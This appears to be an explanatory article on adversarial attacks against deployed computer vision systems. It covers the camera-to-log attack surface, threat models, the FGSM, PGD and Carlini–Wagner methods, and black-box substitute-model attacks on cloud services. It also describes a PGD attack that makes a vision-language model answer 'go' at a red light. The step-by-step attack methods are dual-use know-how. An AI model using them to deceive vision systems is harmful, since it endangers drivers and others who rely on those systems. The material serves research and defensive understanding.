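# Adversarial attacks and configuration risk in deployed computer vision systems

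## How a deployed vision system works and where it can be attacked

Computer vision is the use of computers to extract information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are and whose face it shows. A deployed vision system is one that people rely on outside the laboratory, for instance in a car, at a passport gate or on a website that sorts uploaded pictures. Most of these systems are now built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a computer has tuned using example images.

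Attackers can make a deployed vision system fail in two broad ways. They can give its neural network an image designed to produce a wrong answer, called an adversarial example. Or they can get in through the surrounding equipment, such as a camera with no password or a server that accepts requests from anyone. The same system is exposed to both kinds of attack, although machine-learning researchers have mostly written about the first and security engineers about the second.

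### One image, from lens to log

A warehouse might, for example, have a camera above its gate and software that alerts a guard when a person walks into view. Light from the scene passes through the lens and lands on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) surveys the attacks on this path in autonomous vehicles, where the early stages are much the same as in a security camera. The first attacks on the path happen in front of the lens, where someone can put up a printed picture, project a pattern onto a wall, or aim a strong light at the camera until the sensor saturates.

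The sensor also has weak points. Many sensors read out the grid line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so a light flickering at the right rate leaves stripes across the picture. Sound can disturb a movable lens, and electromagnetic interference can distort the output of some sensors. One attack in the survey injects false image data into the cable behind the sensor, but it requires a group of experts, custom-made equipment and a distance of under ten centimetres.

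An image signal processor then turns the raw readings into colour pixels, reduces noise and often shrinks and compresses the result. At the warehouse, the compressed image travels over a network to a server, where software decodes it back into pixels, resizes it to the dimensions the model requires and rescales the pixel values. These three steps are called preprocessing. An attacker can use a malformed file to exploit a bug in the decoder, or hide a second image among the pixels of the first so that it appears only when the software shrinks the picture. An attacker who can read the preprocessing code learns which size and resizing method to target. Kühr and colleagues found only four attacks on the data-preparation stage, although every camera image passes through it.

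The model then receives the pixels and returns predictions with scores. An outsider can influence only the pixels, but someone who has gained access to the server can replace the weights file, or copy it and study it at leisure.

After the model comes the decision threshold, a number that an engineer chose. Suppose the gate software raises an alert whenever the score for "person" reaches 0.50, and an intruder would normally get 0.62. The intruder doesn't need the software to report a dog or a forklift. A drop to 0.49 will do, and so will an edit to the configuration file that raises the threshold to 0.70. (In face verification the attacker usually pushes the other way: an impostor wants a similarity score *above* the line.)

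The system also has an interface, through which other programs send images and fetch results, as well as logs and storage. An interface that returns exact scores lets an attacker check whether each change to an image helped. Returning only the final label reveals less. Logs may contain images, scores, user names and sometimes access keys. An attacker with access to them could expose the people who walked past the gate, or delete the logs to hide the break-in. Storage holds the footage and often the model file. Logging practice for AI systems is still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change to support the investigation of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

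In their survey, Kühr and colleagues rated each published attack under ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, by how much harm it could do and how easily someone could carry it out. Among attacks on the scene itself, they rated all those using prints or stickers as low or medium risk, often because the attacker needed inside knowledge of the model or specialised equipment. The high-risk scene attacks used lasers, projectors and blinding lights, two of which require only standard equipment and little expertise. They conclude that attacks on the later, software stages generally do more damage but are often harder to carry out because the attacker must first break into the system.

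These judgements are based on published experiments, not counts of incidents on the road. The conclusion about the software stages also relies heavily on the example of the car, whose computers are inside the vehicle. If an operator has put a camera or server on the open internet, an attacker may need only its address to get in, and the software stages can then be easy to attack.

### Scores, loss and gradients

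A classifier assigns a label to a whole image. It computes a score for every label it has (robin, goldfish, minivan), usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and picks the label with the highest score. An object detector handles images with several things in them. It returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, and the software discards the boxes that score too low. A score isn't guaranteed to be the probability that the label is right, and a network can give a nonsensical label a score of 0.98.

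During training, the computer compares the model's scores with the correct answer and calculates the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch. The loss is near zero when the correct label gets a high score and grows as that score falls. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

To know which way to adjust each number, the computer needs the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the *pixels*. Suppose an image had only three grey pixels and the gradient was (0.02, −0.05, 0). Brightening the first pixel by one step would raise the loss by about 0.02. Brightening the second would lower the loss by about 0.05, so the attacker darkens it to raise the loss. A small change to the third would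 make almost no difference. Gradient attacks do this for every pixel of a real photograph at once.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the original image, as a list of pixel values, and δ (delta) for the change that the attacker makes. The adversarial example is the sum of the two, under a limit on the size of the change:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

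The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker may change an image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes the attacker's task as a search for the change within this budget that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean image.

The size of a change to an image is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here are three ways to alter a three-pixel image with the values (100, 150, 200), on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white.

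| Change δ | Altered image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | (103, 146, 200) | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | (104, 154, 204) | 4 | 6.9 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (100, 150, 205) | 5 | 5 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4, an attacker can make the change (4, 4, 4) but not (0, 0, 5). An ℓ2 budget of 5 allows the second change but not the first. So ℓ∞ suits an attacker who changes every value slightly, while ℓ2 leaves room for a stronger change in a few places. On real images, the two measures can give very different sizes for the same change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 4 gives an ℓ∞ size of 4 and an ℓ2 size of about 1,552, so a budget can't be interpreted unless its measure is stated.

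Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions such as 4/255. Guo and colleagues illustrate that budget with a single picture and VGG-19, a well-known image classifier. VGG-19 labels the clean photograph "robin" with a score of 98.23%, but gives a wrong label after the attack moves each value by at most four steps, a change that people cannot see. The attack success rate, successes divided by attempts, measures how often an attack works. To interpret it, readers need to know what the experimenters counted as an attempt, because success on 90% of video frames is a different result from success on 90% of separate drives past a sign. For object detectors, experimenters may also report the share of objects that the detector misses completely after the attack.

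The perturbation budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. If a detailed photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, its ℓ2 distance from the original can be large, though nobody would spot the difference. A loud pattern on a T-shirt exceeds any small per-pixel budget but still works as an attack, because the wearer is limited by the area of the shirt and the colours of the printer. Broader definitions allow for such attacks. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that NIST publishes as AI 100-2, sets no size limit and includes any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

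*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial attacks to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters treated as signs of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images in random noise, a crude attack on machine vision. In 2013, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently worked out how to compute such attacks from gradients. Szegedy's team coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that deep networks for image recognition fail on changes too small for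 people to see. This result drew so much attention from 2014 on that many papers date the field from that year. Biggio and Roli pointed out the mistake in 2017, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of the field, corrects it again.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can access.

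The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive systems (classifiers and detectors, not generators of text or pictures) along these lines, and also by whether they happen during training or deployment. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reported that the most substantial changes since the January 2024 edition were in the section on generative AI.

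In NIST's taxonomy, an attacker's top-level goals are to disrupt the service (availability), force wrong outputs (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). Shining a blinding light at a camera is an attack on availability. Adversarial examples mostly serve attacks on integrity, which are untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Making a stop sign register as anything else is easier than making it register as a speed limit of 45. Some older papers use "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack on a particular user or sample, and call an attack "error-specific" if it aims at a chosen wrong label.

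Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the network's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need minimal knowledge of the system, and sometimes none. They justify white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case.

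Biggio and Roli doubt that any real attacker knows nothing about the target, and they seem to be right. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly which labels it assigns. That is enough to collect similar pictures, train a substitute model and build adversarial examples against it. These examples often work on the target too, which researchers call transfer. Keeping the target's weights secret therefore gives less protection than it might appear to.

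**Capability.** NIST lists six capabilities. For a system already in use, the most relevant are control over the inputs and query access, meaning permission to send images and receive predictions. In practice it matters a great deal how the attacker reaches the system:

- With a digital file, as on a site that accepts uploads, the attacker sets every pixel exactly.
- With a physical object, the attacker controls only one part of the scene, and the pattern has to survive changes of distance, angle and lighting as well as the camera's own processing.
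- With network access, the attacker can send queries and, if the access controls are weak, watch footage, copy the weights or move the threshold. No crafted image need come into it.

A complete threat model might specify an untargeted, black-box attacker who can wear printed clothing but cannot touch the video file. Another might specify a targeted, white-box, digital attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. We can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Even within a single threat model, one accuracy figure can mislead, because the classifier that does better on clean images may lose accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength.

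### Model errors, vulnerabilities and misconfigurations

News reports tend to file every failure of a vision system under "hacked", which runs together events with different causes and different remedies.

A *model error on a crafted input* happens while all the software works as written, so a code review would not find a fault. For example, someone walks up to the warehouse gate in a jacket with an optimised print, the detector gives "person" a score of 0.31, and no alert goes out.

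A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in the code. For example, an attacker uploads an image file whose header gives a false size. The decoding library then writes past the end of its allotted memory, which lets the attacker run commands on the server, possibly without the model ever receiving the image.

A *misconfiguration* is a setting or deployment choice that gives unintended access. For example, if the installer connects the gate camera to the public internet and leaves the live feed without a password, a stranger can watch the gate even though the code has no bug and the model makes no mistake.

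The remedies also differ. The maintainers of a decoding library can fix the faulty line and ship an update, and the warehouse can set a password right away. There is no comparable fix for the jacket. Engineers can retrain the model or add checks, but the known defences tend to reduce accuracy or add computing time, and attackers have broken many of them.

The line between a misconfiguration and a product defect is not always clear. If a manufacturer ships a product with password protection switched off, the manufacturer may call the result a customer's misconfiguration, while the customer may call it a defect. AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is sensible for a standards body, but an operator who used AI 100-2 as the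 only checklist could complete it and still leave a camera unprotected.

The failures also make one another easier to exploit. A stranger who downloads a model file from an unprotected device is no longer a black-box attacker. They can use the weights and the network's design to compute gradients on their own computer and refine a pattern over thousands of attempts, none of which will appear in the operator's logs.

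## Small pixel changes that fool an ImageNet classifier

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, usually with 1,000 labels. Anyone with the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier can make it mislabel almost any photograph by changing each pixel value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which no person would notice. The methods for finding these changes are short enough to derive in full, but it is less settled why the changes exist.

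### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, picked "ostrich" as the answer they wanted, and searched for the closest image to each photograph that the network would call an ostrich. They wrote the search as a minimisation over the altered image x′:

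$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 + L(x',t), \qquad \text{with every value of } x' \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

L(x′, t) is the loss computed with the wrong label t treated as correct, so it is small when the network assigns a high probability to "ostrich". The constant c controls how heavily changes to the original image are penalized. A large c leaves the image almost unchanged and its label the same, while a small c gets it classified as an ostrich but may make it look altered. The experimenters tried several values and kept the closest image that worked. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.006508, a root-mean-square change of about 1.7 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

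Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In a comparison on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, about half the digits were still classified correctly after noise had made them hardly readable. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, as measured on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review). The attack needed a single gradient calculation, whereas the ostrich search ran a full optimisation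 for each picture.

The panda example shows only that such changes exist. For whole test sets, Goodfellow and colleagues used larger pixel changes. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, their network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average score of 96.6%.

### The fast gradient sign method

The panda attack follows from one approximation. For a small change δ, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels predicts the new loss:

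$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice for δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient is (0.02, −0.05, 0), so a budget of one step gives a predicted rise of 0.07. To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any values outside the valid range must then be clipped back to it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best small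 step would follow the gradient itself, changing pixels more where the gradient is larger.

Guo and colleagues made their picture of the misread robin with FGSM, a fast but crude method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, FGSM gives a top-1 error rate (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong) of about 63–69% for budgets between 2 and 32 steps. Increasing the budget sixteenfold thus makes little difference. A likely reason is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a large change goes beyond that region.

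### How 150,528 small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes can fool a classifier by using a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Such a classifier might read a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 values between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. It might give a photograph a raw score, or logit, of z = +3, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts to a confidence of 95%.

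The attacker now lowers every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change pushes the score down by about 0.00004. Together they push it down by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The score falls from +3 to −2.9, and the confidence from 95% to 5%.

If coin flips instead decide which values go up and which go down, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, which here is 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.01/255, or 0.015, and the confidence stays at 95%. To move the score by 5.9 this way, the noise would need steps of about 1.5 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

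In general, if there are n weights of average absolute size m, an attacker can shift the score by εmn, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A larger image allows a larger shift if the weights stay the same size, but if training made the weights proportionally smaller, the shift would not change.

A real linear classifier behaves much like the imaginary one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. That is a large change to each pixel, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them afterward.

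### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already tried repeated FGSM steps when *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put projected gradient descent (PGD) at the centre of its method for attacking and training networks.

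1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to that limit (the projection), and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

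$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

With ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move a pixel from 100 to 103. If its gradient stays positive, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns the last value to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because changes elsewhere in the image have altered the pixel's effect on the loss, the value comes down again. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

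PGD could still get stuck at a point where the loss is well below its maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues picked five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at altered images that lay far apart, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who relies only on gradients won't do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their search cannot rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. They also ran it on images far smaller than those in ImageNet. Guo and colleagues describe later attacks that add momentum and step sizes that adapt during the search.

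### The Carlini–Wagner objective

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fixed the result and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Their ℓ2 attack on a target label t solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

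where Zᵢ is the logit for label i. If the leading rival has a logit of 7 and the target has 4, f is 3, and the optimiser gains by closing the gap. With κ = 0, f drops to zero once the target draws level, and from then on only the size of the change counts. A larger κ requires the target to win by a margin.

The objective resembles the one used for the ostrich pictures, with f in place of the usual training loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst, which was the training loss. They attribute this to the training loss being almost flat around a confidently classified image and very steep near the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the optimiser should keep the change small. Differences between logits change at a steadier rate.

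To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the optimiser adjusts a free variable w and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the attack then rounds the result. If rounding undoes the label change, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the label flips again. A binary search finds c.

They tested their attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a later ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. An attempt counted as a success if the classifier gave the changed image the required label, however large the change. The table gives each ℓ∞ attack's success rate, followed by the average size of its successful changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

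| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

A change of 0.004 is about one step on a pixel's 255-step scale. If an attacker will accept any wrong label, the crudest method, which uses a single gradient, works as well as the best one, provided the attacker can try different limits on the size of the change for each image, as Carlini and Wagner did. The single-gradient method almost never works when the attacker wants a specific label.

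Carlini and Wagner also report making the classifier assign any desired label to an image by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its value by one step. That can't hold for every image, since their averages for chosen labels are between 1.5 and 2.5 steps. This discrepancy hardly affects the practical conclusion, because people wouldn't see a two-step change either. None of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per image.

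### Why the changes exist

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples are spread among normal images much as the rational numbers are spread among the reals. There would be one near every photograph, but adding random noise to the photograph would almost never produce one.

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation. They moved an image along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong label held over a wide, continuous range of ε, which would not happen if the adversarial examples lay in small pockets. Scattered pockets also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks. They argued instead that networks are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, and thousands of small changes then add up much as in the worked example. Carlini and Wagner found support for this on MNIST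 and CIFAR-10. As they moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost in proportion, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly. Many networks are exactly linear inside small regions of the space of images and bend at the borders between them, so one can count the borders that a straight line crosses. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed more borders than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is fair if the assumption is strictly that both images share one linear region. But the network's output along a line can bend slightly many times and still be nearly straight overall, which is all that the adding-up argument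 requires.

Mądry and colleagues found that some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. This is impossible in a linear classifier, because any change that opposes the gradient lowers the loss. As the allowed perturbation size grew, successful perturbations were less and less related to the original gradient. Linearity seems to be a good explanation of why very small perturbations work, but a poor one for larger perturbations.

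It also leaves open why training should produce weights that respond to patterns no person can see. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, those patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

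$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if the agreement survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label of an ordinary image but becomes misleading after a small adversarial change. Suppose some fine texture measured +0.01 in cat photographs and −0.01 in dog photographs, with a typical spread of 0.003 around each. A classifier that relied on the texture alone would almost never be wrong, but an attacker who could lower the measurement by 0.02 would make it label almost every cat photograph as a dog. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over the texture.

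To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random other class for each training image. They made a small adversarial change so that an existing network assigned the image to that class, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, nearly all the new labels would look wrong, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as trucks. The researchers trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the normal data scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

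In a harsher version, the relabelling followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. Only the adversarial change linked those images to their new labels, so it evidently carried information that applies to ordinary photographs.

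The journal *Distill* published a set of replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the adversarial changes also carry faint traces of visible features. He found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. They are less of a problem in the fixed-rule version, because its visible features point towards the wrong class and learning from them lowers accuracy.

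*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) disputes this inference. Wallace trained a network on *unaltered* images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the normal test set. He therefore treats the result of Ilyas and colleagues as one case of learning from errors, which doesn't require special features in the perturbations. This weakens the experiment as proof that such features exist, but doesn't show that they are absent. Another result from Ilyas and colleagues makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the quirks of one network. Five different network designs learned from images made to fool a single ResNet-50, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

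*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents adversarial examples that fool the network they were built to attack, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. At least some adversarial examples are therefore just defects in the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are *one* source of vulnerability. Their response to the critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), credits them with refining the account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) continues the dispute, arguing that non-robust features are useful mainly to networks trained on labelled images and lose most of their value when training doesn't use labels.

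The linear account and the feature account are compatible, since the first concerns how small changes add up inside a network and the second concerns why the network gives weight to patterns people can't see. The feature account is more discouraging for engineers, because a network that ignored every fragile pattern would lose information that makes it accurate.

### Ranked lists and a traffic light

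Newer attacks go after outputs richer than a single label. RisingAttacK, which researchers at North Carolina State University presented in 2025, rearranges a classifier's ranked list of guesses. An attacker might want "cat" first, "toaster" second and "violin" third, which requires

$$Z_{\text{cat}} > Z_{\text{toaster}} > Z_{\text{violin}} > \text{every other logit}$$

*QuadAttack* (2023) had already applied quadratic programming, which minimises a squared quantity under linear conditions, to ordered lists of this kind. RisingAttacK uses *sequential* quadratic programming, which generally replaces a complicated problem with a simple approximation near the current point, solves that, moves to a new point, and repeats.

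Bild's *Tiny Tweaks That Blind AI* reports that RisingAttacK can reorder up to 30 labels and had near-perfect success against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DEiT-B. ViT-B and DEiT-B are transformers, a design that came years after AlexNet, so newer designs have not removed the weakness. The ranking matters wherever software uses more than the top guess, as in Bild's examples of medical triage and search engines. Bild also writes that the attack can make objects invisible to a vision system, but the results he describes concern only the ranking of labels. He does not give the size of the changes or the number of images.

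In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated PGD on PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google that takes a picture and text and answers in words. One part of the model converts the picture into tokens, the units of a language model's input and output, and a language model then processes them together with the question. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", PaliGemma 2 answers "stop".

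The model picks whichever token has the highest logit, so the attacker can treat it as a classifier with one class for every token it knows. NVIDIA defined the loss as

$$L = -(Z_{\text{go}} - Z_{\text{stop}})$$

and adjusted the pixels to reduce it. After 4 of 20 steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8 "go" was ahead by 13.3 to 9.1, and at the end it led by 13.7 to 5.6. Most of that swing came from suppressing "stop"; the logit for "go" rose by less than 2. With a different target token, the same procedure made the model answer "eject", a word that the designer of a driving system might never have planned for. The example involves one photograph and a general-purpose model that wasn't driving anything, so it shows that the old method carries over and gives no success rate.

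### What white-box access leaves out

All of these are white-box attacks on digital files. The attacker sets every pixel value exactly and knows what preprocessing will follow. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the attacker also knows the exact question that will accompany the picture.

Nobody in front of a camera has that kind of control, and the sensor's own noise can easily be larger than a single step. NVIDIA also optimised a visible patch for the traffic-light scene, but judged it unlikely to work as a printed sticker because it would have to be placed to the exact pixel. Even an uploaded file may not reach the model intact if the website recompresses it first.

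The 100% success rates therefore mean that nearly every photograph the model classifies correctly has another very close to it that the model gets wrong. They do not measure how often an attack on a working system would succeed. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because attackers without the weights can build an attack on another model and transfer it to the target, but transfer sometimes fails, at a rate that depends on the target.

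For some deployed systems, the attacker doesn't need a substitute model. PaliGemma 2 is free to download, as are standard versions of the networks that RisingAttacK fooled. If a company deploys such a model unchanged, any attacker can compute its gradients from the public weights, even if the company's servers are secure. If the company first retrains the model on its own images, the public weights no longer match exactly, and an attack computed on them may or may not work on the retrained model.

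## Attacks on cloud image-recognition services through their query interface

Companies such as Google and Clarifai sell image recognition over the internet. A customer's program sends a picture to the service's query interface and receives labels, usually with scores. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, so an outsider is limited to black-box attacks. The attacker can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the service, or send many slightly different pictures and use the results to find which changes help. Some of the most efficient attacks combine the two methods.

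### Training a substitute from the target's own labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model with nothing but a handful of images and the labels that the target gave them:

1. Collect a few images of the kind that the target classifies, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
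3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Move a copy of each image one step in the direction that most raises the substitute's score for its label, and add the copies to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2.

The fourth step uses the same arithmetic as the fast gradient sign method, but to produce training images that show where the target switches from one label to another. When the experimenters sent images altered with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

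"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on MetaMind, a company that trained networks on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and got back access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design and weights they couldn't inspect. They trained substitute networks on labels they got by querying this classifier, then used the substitutes to compute adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause misclassification. One substitute began with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly, yet the adversarial examples computed on it made MetaMind's classifier mislabel 78.72% of the digits. A substitute that began with 150 MNIST digits raised this to 84.24%. Against classifiers the researchers trained on Amazon's and Google's platforms,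 the rates were 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries.

These rates come from an easy version of the problem. Each attempt altered one of 10,000 test digits, and any wrong label counted as a success. The perturbation budget was 0.3, which would be obvious in most photographs. Amazon's classifier misread about 8% of unaltered digits. It was a simple linear model, and the substitute that fooled it most often was of the same type. The researchers had trained all three targets themselves on a public dataset. They showed that labels are enough to build a useful substitute, but they did not attack the ready-made recognition services that those companies sell.

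Imitating one of those services would take far more data. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for a model as large as GPT-3, and that investigators could easily trace the attack to them. But an attacker doesn't need to train a substitute if a suitable model is free to download.

### Borrowing several models at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used five public ImageNet classifiers. An attack on one usually made the others give *some* wrong answer, but they gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. The researchers reasoned that an image which fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore averaged the probabilities that k models assign to the target label t and searched for an image that makes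 the average high:

$$\text{minimise}\quad -\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i(t \mid x')\Big)$$

When the attack averaged four of the five models, the one left out gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which model it was.

The researchers then sent the images to Clarifai, whose models, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of 100 images made using a single network, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% received labels close to the target. With four networks, the figures rose to 76% and 18%. A picture of a dog sled, altered to be classified as a rosehip, received the labels "cherry, branch, fruit". Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge what counted as close. The changes to the images were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps on the 255-step pixel scale for the single network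 and 31 for the four, compared with 1.7 for the ostrich pictures in the previous section.

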